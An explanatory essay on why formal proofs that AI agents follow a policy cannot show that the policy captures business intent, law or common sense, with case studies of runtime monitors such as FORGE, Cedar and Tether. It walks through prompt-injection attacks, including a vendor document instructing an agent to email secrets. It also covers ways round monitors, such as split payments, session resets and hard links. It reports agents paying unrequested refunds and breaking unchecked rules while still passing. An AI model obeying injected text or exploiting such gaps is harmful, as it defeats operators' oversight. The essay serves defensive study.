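# The gap between formal specifications and business intent, legal obligation and common sense in verifying AI systems

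## What a proof of conformance shows and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as a written description requires. Engineers have used it to prove properties of compilers and operating systems, and developers now apply it to AI agents. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by acting in other systems as well as producing text. It acts through tools, which are operations its operator makes available, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying a refund. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies now connect agents to customer records, billing, personnel and security systems all at once. An instruction in an agent's prompt does not reliably keep it from misusing its tools, so operators look for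 stronger safeguards.

A specification is a written statement of what a system must or must not do. It is formal if it is written in a logical language that a machine can check. An agent's specification is usually a policy, a set of rules for which actions the agent may take. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. A proof that an agent conforms to its policy can be about the software around the language model rather than the model's inner workings. This software is typically a runtime monitor, which checks each proposed action against the policy before the action takes effect.

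A proof of conformance is very reliable evidence that a system follows its policy, if the proof's assumptions hold. A proof checker cannot check whether the policy captures what the operator wanted, what the law requires or what any sensible person would take for granted.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *Product Verification*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, defines verification as proof that a product conforms to its requirements or specifications. Validation examines whether the product will do what the customer intended in the environment where the customer will use it. An agent that obeys a rule against paying more than $500 without approval passes verification against that rule, but it fails validation if it also turns away customers with valid claims.

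Validation can begin before there is a product to examine. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) list the usual tests of a finished system, but they also ask whether the requirements properly represent the customer's need. A formal proof that a system meets its specification is an unusually strong form of verification, but it does not show whether the specification represents that need.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

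*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the distinction a notation that shows the missing steps. The paper is about software written by coding agents, but the structure also applies to an agent that pays refunds.

| Symbol | Name | In the case of a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| P | Implementation | The agent together with the software that checks its payments |
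| R | Requirements | "Refunds above $500 need approval" |
| M | Environment model | Assumptions, for instance that the record shows "approved" only after a manager has approved |
| I | Intent | What the operator wants, including what nobody wrote down |
| W | World | The actual customers, staff, records and payment systems |
| E | Evaluator | The tests, review or proof by which someone accepts P |

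A proof establishes that P satisfies R under M, meaning that the implementation meets the requirements in every situation the environment model allows. The operator needs P to satisfy I in W. Inferring this from the proof requires two further premises, that R captures I and that M represents W. The proof does not establish either premise, because it takes R and M as given. Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between R and I the requirement gap, and the difference between M and W the model gap.

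The argument is easy to put in terms of sets. Let B(P, M) be the behaviours that P can produce in the modelled environment and B(P, W) those it can produce in the world. Let A(R) be the behaviours that R permits and A(I) those that the responsible people would accept. Then:

- the proof gives B(P, M) ⊆ A(R);
- the operator needs B(P, W) ⊆ A(I);
- the missing premises are B(P, W) ⊆ B(P, M) and A(R) ⊆ A(I).

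The three inclusions together imply the conclusion, but they are not necessary for it. An agent may never use the latitude that a loose rule leaves it, and the situation that the model omitted may never occur. In such cases the operator has been lucky, and the proof gives no reason to expect that to continue.

Another gap, the evaluation gap, arises when E accepts P even though P violates R in some situation that M admits. Suppose a programmer writes the $500 check to compare amounts as text instead of as numbers. Tests with refunds of $501 and $900 pass, but the check misses a refund of $1,000 because "1000" comes before "500" in alphabetical order. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that tests cover finitely many inputs, whereas a proof covers all possible ones. An attempt to prove the faulty check correct for every amount would fail and reveal the error. For a fixed R and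 M, a sound proof therefore closes the evaluation gap, if the proof checker works. It cannot close the other gaps, because it takes R and M as given, including any mistakes in them.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, divide the problem somewhat differently, into four gaps, but they agree that verification alone cannot close the requirement and model gaps. They start from a formula by the software engineering researchers Zave and Jackson, in which the specification and the assumptions about the environment must together entail what the stakeholders require. Proving this entailment requires a written statement of those requirements. But according to Krentsel and colleagues, intent has no authoritative recorded form, and any attempt to record it produces another version of R.

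Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that careful writing of R and M has closed the gaps. They say that people hold part of their intent tacitly and discover another part only when they see the system run, and give the example of a stakeholder who recognises the need for human approval after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Reasoning inside the model M cannot reveal what M leaves out, and a more detailed description of the world is a larger M with the same limit.

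They allow an exception for bounded cases. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers between 0 and 255 and must return (x + y) mod 256. There are 65,536 pairs of inputs, the requirement fits in one line, and the rules of Boolean logic are fixed, so an engineer can certify that both gaps are closed for that property. Timing, power consumption and behaviour under faults would each need additions to R and M. Rules for agents vary in how closely they resemble the adder's requirement. "The agent never calls the tool that deletes accounts" is fairly similar. "The agent pays refunds as the company would wish" is very different, and operators usually care about this second kind of rule.

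### Permitted sets that are too wide or too narrow

A proof shows that behaviour stays inside A(R), the set that the requirements permit. That set can include behaviour nobody wanted or exclude behaviour the operator would have welcomed, and most real rules have both faults. Only the first fault can undermine the conclusion that the agent behaves acceptably. The second prevents useful work and is easy to overlook in a proof, because an agent that refuses every request satisfies any policy made up only of prohibitions.

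It can be hard to tell from reading a specification that it permits incorrect programs. Lahiri describes a formal specification, written by the language model GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade duplicates, but didn't require the result to contain all the common elements. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". Automated testing showed that a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

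A constructed example shows the same thing in a business rule. A shop's policy is that refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. In logic:

for every refund r: if amount(r) > 500, then approved(r).

Here "approved" is a predicate, a named property that is true or false of a given refund. Suppose a customer claims $800 for a broken appliance, and the agent pays the claim as two $400 refunds without telling a manager. The condition "amount above 500" is false for each payment, so the rule holds, and a proof checker will confirm that every action complied. The proof is correct, but the formal rule doesn't match the owner's intention, because it applies to each payment separately and the owner who wrote "refunds" was thinking of the total a customer gets back for a claim.

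*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper without an experiment, describes a similar case. A purchasing agent may spend at most $100 per purchase without approval and at most $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, for a total of $270 that day. Each purchase passes the check because the check covers only one step at a time. This is an evaluation gap, and a proof about whole runs would expose it because the daily limit is part of the policy. The refund policy sets no limit on the total, so even a proof about whole runs would find no violation.

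The obvious repair is a cumulative limit:

for every refund r: if the refunds to the same customer account over the past 30 days, including r, total more than $500, then approved(r).

The second $400 would bring the total to $800, so the agent can no longer pay it without approval. But the new rule does not stop a customer with two accounts from receiving $400 on each for the same appliance, since neither account passes the limit. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that the total in their remedy is only as reliable as the records linking payments to a person, and that a longer history does not help if payments are recorded under the wrong names. The rule also delays harmless refunds. If a customer returns a $300 coat on the 2nd of the month and a faulty $250 lamp on the 20th, the total reaches $550 and the lamp refund has to wait for a manager's approval, even though these are ordinary returns,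 well below the sum that worried the owner.

Whether the two-account case belongs to the requirement gap or the model gap depends on how the shop worded its rule. If the rule is written in terms of accounts, R fails to capture the intent. If it is written in terms of customers and the software assumes each customer has one account, M misdescribes the world. The shop loses the money in either case, but the repair differs.

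Stettler and colleagues measured a similar gap when testing their own company's product in a simulated setting. They had six language models handle a request for a $1,200 refund under a limit of $500 per call. The intended response was to pay nothing and escalate. With no enforced limit and all tools visible, the agents paid a refund in 54 of 60 runs. With the product in place, no refund above $500 went out in 60 runs, but in nine of them the agent paid $500 that the customer had not agreed to accept as a substitute. In three more runs, the agent paid nothing but failed to complete the escalation. The other 48 went as intended. Only one attempt above $500 reached the check, so the absence of larger refunds should be interpreted with some caution. The nine partial payments are more instructive because each complied with the limit, so a proof that the limit always holds would not have ruled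 them out. The shop's cumulative rule has the same defect, since it stops the second $400 but lets the first go out unapproved.

Institutions with long experience of split payments consider knowledge and intention as well as totals. Under the eCFR's *Aggregation*, a section of the US federal regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one for reporting purposes if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. The eCFR's *Structured transactions* also bans structuring transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, whatever the total. For US Army purchase cards, *Split Purchases* defines a split purchase as intentionally breaking down a known requirement to stay under a limit. A cardholder who orders goods for $6,000 on Monday and, on a new request, for another $5,000 on Wednesday has done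 nothing wrong, because the second request was unknown on Monday. A simple limit of $10,000 a week would block the second order.

A formal policy can include such conditions, for example a predicate "known at the time of the first purchase". A person or system must then set its value for each purchase, and the proof takes that value as given. The rule is closer to the intention, but more depends on the record being correct.

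### Smith's argument of 1985

The argument is older than AI agents. Brian Cantwell Smith presented it in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, when the US Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on program verification. He opened with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way. The officers who assessed the threat doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time. The radar had picked up the rising moon. The system's designers had not thought of the moon, and Smith saw no reason to believe that a formal specification and a proof would have made them think of it.

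The false alarm is an example of the model gap. Smith illustrated the requirement gap with a program that factors numbers. Its specification requires it to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof was valid, but the specification had not excluded 1. Once the programmer excludes 1, the program may return −1 and −14.

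Smith concluded that a so-called proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He proposed calling this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Logic has a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, he argued, but there was no theory of how the model relates to the world, which is where systems commonly fail. He also saw that specifications can accept bad systems and reject good ones. A plastic bag that stays cool might satisfy a contract for a refrigerator that fixes its temperature, power use, cost and volume. A perfectly good refrigerator would fail the same contract if the customer put a running toaster inside it.

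He saw some value in verification, because writing a proof forces people to state their assumptions and they often discover mistakes as they do it. Some of his other doubts are now out of date. He said verification could handle programs of several hundred lines, and he saw no reason to assume that the methods would scale.

### The proof of the seL4 kernel

The seL4 microkernel is the best-known evidence that proofs of conformance can scale. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. seL4's developers have machine-checked proofs that its C code behaves precisely as the specification describes "and nothing more". For some configurations, they have also proved that the binary code the processor runs matches the C code, and that the kernel stops programs from changing data, interfering with each other's resources or learning each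 other's information without authorisation.

*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind seL4's proofs. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, and they leave out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They also assume that the hardware works as its formal model predicts and that the software manages the processor's caches correctly. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. The proof of confidentiality does not cover timing channels, through which one program can infer another's secrets from how long operations take. Work can remove some assumptions. For example, the developers no longer have to trust the compiler where they have verified the binary code. But they write that some assumptions about the physical world always remain and have to be validated by other means.

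The record since the main proof in 2009 fits this division closely. The seL4 developers report that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. This is strong evidence for the value of proof, but seL4 is a favourable case because an engineer can read 340 lines of assembly code. The environment model of a refund agent has to cover customers, managers and the honesty of the records, which nobody can review line by line.

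Even for the kernel, the developers concede that users may expect things that the proved properties do not capture. They still run functional tests on verified code, partly to confirm that the kernel's interface does what they intended, as opposed to what they specified.

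## How an agent's actions are checked against a formal policy

The seL4 proofs cover the kernel's own code, but developers of AI agents usually leave the language model unproved and check what it tries to do. The model only produces text describing a tool call, such as sending an email or paying a refund, and ordinary software carries out the call. The Amazon Web Services post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that controls belong at this step. Malicious text can override the instructions in a prompt, but a program outside the model applies the same rules whatever the model produces.

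In the conceptual paper *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out that ordinary access control can stop a forbidden action but usually doesn't account for what the agent did earlier. An agent that may read a customer database and send email could leak the database, even though neither permission looks dangerous by itself. To catch the leak, a monitor has to judge each proposed action in light of earlier ones.

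### FORGE's enforcement loop

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a runtime monitor that does this. They call it FORGE, and earlier versions of the work used the name PCAS. In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. This kind of attack is known as prompt injection. The agent reads the document, opens a sensitive internal file and tries to email an outside recipient. FORGE then goes through these steps:

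1. It intercepts the call to the email tool. FORGE wraps the functions through which agent software runs its tools, so the call has to wait for a verdict.
2. It finds the events that led to the call in a graph of past messages, tool calls and tool results. An arrow connects each event to any later event that it may have influenced.
3. It assembles a set of facts about the proposed action, the verified identity of whoever the agent is acting for, and the events in the graph.
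4. It applies the policy's rules to these facts and derives everything that follows from them, including any permission or denial.
5. It blocks the action if any rule produces a denial, even if another rule permits it. If there is a permission and no denial, it releases the action. If there is neither, it follows a default that the operator has chosen.

The arrows stand for possible influence, since nobody can tell which parts of a conversation shaped a model's output. FORGE therefore treats each message from a model as dependent on every message the model had already received, which leads it to block too much rather than too little. When FORGE denies an action, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

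### Reading a Datalog rule

FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a logical language that computer scientists first developed for querying databases. This rule blocks the email:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". Read aloud, the rule is: deny action a if a sends something to an outside recipient, untrusted input has influenced a, and a carries secrets. Two more rules define "tainted":

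`Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).`

`Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).`

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. The second rule can apply to its own results, so the label passes along a chain of any length. A similar pair of rules passes on the label for secrets. In the example, the vendor's document is recorded as untrusted, the internal file as sensitive, and the email as depending on both, so all three conditions for a denial hold.

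Given a finite set of facts, a Datalog policy always produces an answer, and always the same one. Datalog also treats anything it cannot derive as false, so the effect of a missing fact depends on how the rule is worded. A rule that denies a call unless it was approved will block the call if the approval was never recorded, but the email rule will allow the message to be sent if nobody has marked the vendor's document as untrusted.

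Because the graph keeps the history, rules can also refer to the order of actions and to totals. Palumbo and colleagues tried FORGE with a coding agent that could publish its changes to a shared repository. Their policy blocks publication until a security scan run after the recent edits has covered them all. Another rule blocks further edits once the unscanned changes total more than 1,000 lines. The shop's cumulative refund limit would need the same kind of sum.

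### What FORGE guarantees

The guarantee is that if the policy produces a denial for an action, that action never executes. It depends on three conditions:

- FORGE intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect.
- The facts it uses are a true account of the relevant events, dependencies, actions and identities.
- The policy represents what the user intends.

The first two conditions are part of the environment model, which Krentsel and colleagues call M. The third is the premise that R captures I. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE cannot supply this premise, because if a policy leaves out a condition, "runtime enforcement cannot recover the missing intent".

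FORGE's own airline policy shows how a formal rule can differ from the written policy it encodes. The written policy requires the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it. The Datalog version accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation and does not tie it to a particular reservation, so a customer who says yes to one change also satisfies the check for the next. FORGE would enforce this rule without error and still allow the second change. FORGE also depends on intercepting the agent's actions, and agent code that writes directly to a network connection can bypass the monitor. Operators can have a language model translate a written policy into Datalog, but nothing guarantees that the translation is correct.

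Where the conditions hold, the guarantee is much stronger than any a prompt can provide, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack or obeying the prompt. In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, a document contained hidden instructions for the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. A prompt forbidding such leaks failed in all five trials. FORGE prevented the leak in all five trials under each of three policy settings, and the agent still completed a legitimate email task every time.

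In another test, a group of agents answered three questions about drug safety, with five trials of each, and needed approval before consulting a government database. Without FORGE, 40 unapproved requests went through. With it, the agents still attempted 40, but FORGE blocked them all. The agents reached the correct answer in every trial, with or without FORGE. The message after a denial told the agent to keep asking until it received approval, so the test shows that the agents followed the procedure, but not that the approval was a meaningful check.

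### Results in customer service

A larger test used *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents. In each task, an agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model, which is given a scenario to follow. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. The airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Scores depend mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state, and in some tasks also on what the agent told the customer.

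Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail policies into Datalog. They tested three language models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, running each task four times with FORGE and four times without. All the agents had the written policy in their prompts. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks. The retail difference is small enough to be due to chance. The airline gain came from two models, GPT-5.2 (63.0% to 77.5%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (78.5% to 86.0%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

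The airline gain appeared only where FORGE blocked an action, which makes it more likely that FORGE caused it. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of an airline task and a model. In those 33, the success rate was 38.6% without FORGE and 69.7% with it. In the other 117, it was 84.8% both with and without FORGE. Typical blocked actions were cancelling a reservation that did not qualify and adding bags that the customer had not asked for. The agent could then read the explanation and correct itself, and 52 of the 68 airline trials with a blocked action ended in success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also reports that blocking a forbidden change can save a task that would otherwise have failed unnoticed.

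These are success rates, and an agent can succeed while breaking rules. In the retail runs without FORGE, the researchers found 17 trials in which the agent had looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials received full marks.

FORGE's Datalog rules were incomplete as well. Both company policies allow only one tool call at a time, but neither the benchmark's scoring nor the Datalog rules covered this. In the airline tasks, agents broke this rule in about a third of the turns in which they used tools, with or without FORGE. These violations did not breach FORGE's guarantee, which covers only the rules that someone has written in Datalog.

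### The cost of rules that block too much

The results for prompt injection are less encouraging. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while some of the text they read contains an attacker's instructions. Palumbo and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and ran each configuration five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones. In every configuration below, the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

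| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Plus a list of permitted tools, chosen by a model for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Plus FORGE, checking where each value came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Plus FORGE, checking whether the agent has read untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

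FORGE's own policy, in the third row, cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. The 0.9% represents 43 runs and overstates the harm, because in 33 of them FORGE blocked the attacker's actions but AgentDojo still counted the attack as a success. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE did not check.

FORGE also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%, or roughly 100 fewer out of 485 runs. It blocked at least one action in 151 of the ordinary runs, and the agent completed only 36 of those. In the airline test, by contrast, agents recovered from most denials. GPT-4o may be worse at recovering, but the rules also differ. The airline rules state conditions for doing the job properly, so a blocked action was often a mistake. The AgentDojo rules use a value's origin as evidence of what the user wants, so they can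 block an action when a legitimate value comes from an unexpected place.

The last two rows of the table show how much the choice of rules matters. Both policies ran on the same monitor under the same guarantee, and a proof that the monitor enforces its policy would be equally valid for both. The stricter policy refuses every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The other still allows an email if the user named the recipient. The agent completed 29.3 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks under the second policy, with almost no difference in security.

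The more permissive policy was too strict in some ways, but it also had loopholes. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy identifies that file from the listing and allows the agent to delete only that one. But if the agent reads the listing again after the deletion, another file has become the largest, and the original rule would allow the agent to delete that too. The researchers added a rule to prevent this. They left another gap open, which appeared only in tests without the repeated request. The user wanted a hotel in Paris below a certain price, and the attacker's text asked for the most expensive one on the same dates. The policy did not check the price, so the agent made the attacker's booking in three runs.

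### Cedar and Amazon's controls for agents

Amazon sells a runtime monitor as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the feature left preview in March. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call and blocks it unless a policy permits it.

The policies are written in Cedar, an open-source authorization language for specifying who may do what. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action, for a given user and resource, under stated conditions (*AutoCedar*, 2026). One of AWS's examples permits a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. As in FORGE, a prohibition overrides a permission. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

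Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory of past requests, so it is simple enough for software to translate a set of policies into a mathematical formula and reason about every possible request. The analysis can detect a rule that permits nothing because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. It can also show the effect of an edit. In another AWS example, an administrator changes the exception for limited-edition products so that it applies only to orders above 200 items. The analysis shows that the new policy permits more, although the extra condition may look like a restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items used to fail and now goes through. Such a report can reveal a mismatch with what the administrator meant, but the administrator still has to recognise it.

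The disadvantage is that Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so it gives the same answer to the same request every time. The shop's agent could pay $400 twice, because Cedar checks each payment separately. Software outside Cedar could keep a running total and supply it with each request, but *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which describes translating instructions into Cedar, still lists the lack of memory as a limitation for agents.

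In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions about past events. A Dogwood rule can require an earlier approval or limit the total value of transfers, and AgentCore supports such rules. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on these conditions. An operator who needs a cumulative limit therefore cannot use those tools to look for mistakes in it.

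A formal rule can easily be wrong by a single word. InfoQ describes a $5,000 limit on transfers and an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third.

AgentCore's history also covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a determined caller can reset a count by starting a new session. A shop that used such a count to cap refunds would again be open to split payments. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to write to the history these rules depend on, so operators need to secure that history first.

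### Proofs about every sequence of actions

FORGE and AgentCore check actions one at a time, while the agent is running. A developer may also want to know in advance that no sequence of permitted actions can end badly. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Google DeepMind, proves this kind of property once, before the agent starts. The proof covers the policy but not the agent's code or its language model, which *Tether* assumes an attacker may control.

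Tether checks the commands that an agent types into a terminal. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, monitors what the command does, and keeps the results only if the policy allows them. Every file has a label, such as public or sensitive, which passes to any file that receives its contents. For example, an agent might upload a harmless report, copy a confidential inventory into it, and upload it again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second because the report's label has changed, even though the two upload commands are identical.

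The policy is written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs for a computer to check. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of a policy with 24 rules, including that secret data never leaves the local machines. Tether uses a language model to draft a proof by induction, which shows that a property holds at the start and that no permitted action can break it. Lean then checks the proof. The result covers every starting state and every permitted sequence of actions, whatever its length. Someone still has to decide whether these seven properties are the right ones, but seven short statements are easier to review than 24 rules with long lists of exceptions.

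Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents. It blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, but also 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Auto Mode, a monitor in which a language model judges each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2%). It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, whose effects are not visible in the command itself.

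Tether's false-alarm rate may be higher outside these benchmarks, because the researchers refined the policy on runs from them until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones. Even a 4.7% rate could be a burden. If one run in a thousand were an attack, there would be about 47 false alarms for every attack. Most false alarms in the test came from unrequested edits to protected system files, for instance while installing software. Sistla and colleagues consider those denials correct, but a user who wanted the software installed might not.

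The proofs also assume that Tether describes each command correctly. When the researchers had an agent attack an early version, the agent succeeded 40% of the time, partly because Tether did not yet track hard links, which give one file a second name. After the researchers fixed this and similar faults, the agent's success rate fell to zero.

Monitors of this kind cannot detect some attacks. An agent can put malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit, and no rule about files, labels or network addresses can distinguish this from a legitimate edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other could be judged only by understanding their content.

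A formal rule can depend on a language model's judgment. In a FORGE policy for a personal assistant, a model checks whether each reply about someone's availability reveals the reason for an absence, such as a medical appointment. If the model detects such a disclosure, FORGE blocks the reply. But if the model misses a cleverly worded disclosure, FORGE treats the rule as satisfied and lets the reply through, private information included.

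## What written policies leave out of business intent and common sense

FORGE, Cedar and Tether enforce whatever policy their operators give them, so they enforce the operators' intent only to the extent that the policy states it. Krentsel and colleagues list four ways written requirements depart from intent: omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. Their examples are mostly about networks and databases, but a shop's refund policy can go wrong in the same ways.

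### Omission, ambiguity, conflict and change

Suppose the policy allows refunds within 30 days to anyone with a receipt. The owner assumes that the money goes back to the card the customer paid with, but the written policy omits this. When a customer asks for a $300 refund on a different card, the agent pays. It would do the same for a thief who had found the receipt.

The phrase "within 30 days of purchase" is ambiguous. A customer orders a sofa on 1 March, receives it on 25 March and reports a broken leg on 10 April, 40 days after the order but 16 days after delivery. Whoever turns the policy into logic has to choose whether the 30 days start at order or delivery, and the agent will then apply that choice to every customer.

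A conflict arises if the shop also promises to settle every claim within 24 hours. A customer claims $800 on Saturday morning, and the only manager who can approve the refund is away until Monday. The agent has to break one of the two rules, and the policy doesn't rank them.

A good rule can become a bad one when the business changes. The owner set the $500 approval limit when the shop sold kettles and toasters. Five years later it sells washing machines, most refunds exceed $500, and the manager approves them in batches without reading them. The owner would now choose a higher limit, but a proof that the agent follows the old one is still valid.

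Formal methods help find contradictions and ambiguities. Software can search for situations in which two formal rules cannot both hold, and a person who has to pick a date for the sofa will probably notice the ambiguity. Omissions are harder to find because there is no text to examine.

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe Jitskit, their system in which language-model agents write a complete database from a specification. One specification set an "8 GB memory budget", and the first viable database used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the start of the test. The person who wrote the specification had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory free. After the researchers added a field for this headroom, the same agent left about 15% free.

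### Why more drafting does not finish the job

That repair worked, and a shop could likewise add a rule about which card receives the money. Such rules are worth adding, but nobody can generally show that the list of rules is complete.

Written policies are incomplete partly because much of what people know is tacit. People can often judge a case more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgment. A shop assistant may turn down a pair of worn boots without being able to define how much wear is too much. People also leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

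Written policies also leave things out because people find out what they want by seeing results. An owner might let the agent offer store credit instead of cash, and object only when the first month's records show that elderly customers accept credit they never spend. Interviewing the owner beforehand would not have uncovered this objection, because the owner had not yet formed it.

The number of cases is another obstacle. If 20 yes-or-no facts can affect a refund, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and nobody can mark each one as acceptable or not. Even a complete table would cover only the 20 facts someone had thought of.

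Krentsel and colleagues argue against replacing the table with a program that predicts the owner's judgments, because past judgments do not determine future ones. Suppose the owner has approved several thousand refunds, all below $100. "Approve everything" and "approve everything below $100" both fit that record, but only the first rule would approve a $1,000 refund. A program of explicit rules would have to reproduce how the owner applies tacit knowledge, handles unfamiliar cases and changes her mind. Expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, similarly encoded specialists' judgment as rules, and their rule collections became inconsistent and expensive to maintain. Economists who study contracts also hold that no document can provide for every relevant event.

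### McCarthy's qualification problem

AI researchers have long faced this difficulty. In 1960 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program that would store common sense as sentences of logic and deduce what to do. He recalled in *Circumscription* (1980) that trouble began as soon as anyone tried to write the sentences. For example, a rowboat can take people across a river if it has unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Adding further conditions makes the rule almost impossible to use, and "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements". He called this the qualification problem.

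McCarthy illustrated this with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. When the questioner rules out bridges, the person suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. All of this is consistent with the puzzle's text, and translating the text into logic would not help.

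McCarthy's remedy was to reason by default. People assume that a boat will carry them across unless something prevents it, and that nothing prevents it unless they have a reason to think otherwise. His method for expressing this in logic, circumscription, can be shown with two rules for refunds:

- if final_sale(x), then exception(x);
- if returned_within_30_days(x) and not exception(x), then pay(x).

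A customer returns a coat after ten days, and the record shows that it was not a final-sale item. Ordinary logic does not yield the conclusion that the shop should pay. The first rule makes every final-sale item an exception, but it leaves open that other things are exceptions too. Circumscription closes this opening by adding a formula, which holds for any property Φ:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → exception(x)) → ∀x (exception(x) → Φ(x)).

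Here A(Φ) is the first rule with Φ in place of "exception". The formula means that if Φ meets every requirement in the rule for exceptions, and everything with Φ is an exception, then every exception has Φ. When Φ is "final_sale", both conditions hold, so final-sale items are the only exceptions. The coat is not one of them, so the shop should pay.

Suppose the shop then adds a rule that stolen goods are exceptions, and the police have reported this coat stolen. The earlier conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary logic a new premise can never remove a conclusion, so logicians call McCarthy's kind of reasoning non-monotonic. It lets the shop add exceptions without changing the payment rule. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), McCarthy developed this into a general method of assuming as little abnormality as the facts allow. Datalog's treatment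 of missing facts and Cedar's overriding prohibitions are simpler versions of the idea.

Default reasoning accounts only for exceptions that someone has supplied. Before the shop added the rule about stolen goods, the same reasoning would have approved the stolen coat. McCarthy wrote that people solving a puzzle can rely on a convention that nothing else is relevant, but someone who met these six travellers at a real river would have to treat that as a hypothesis. The conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. Defaults therefore save policy writers from repeating every exception in every rule, but the writers still have to think of the exceptions.

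### What agent benchmarks leave unstated

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for safe and secure behaviour in tool-using agents to see how much of the expected behaviour was written down. Of these, 49 (61%) gave the agent no safety or security requirements and relied on unstated common sense. One benchmark, for example, tests whether an agent refuses to forge a passport but never tells it that safety takes priority over the user's request. Another 19 (24%) stated only goals with undefined terms, such as an instruction not to fulfil "anything unsafe". Only seven had rules precise enough to check, and five were unclear.

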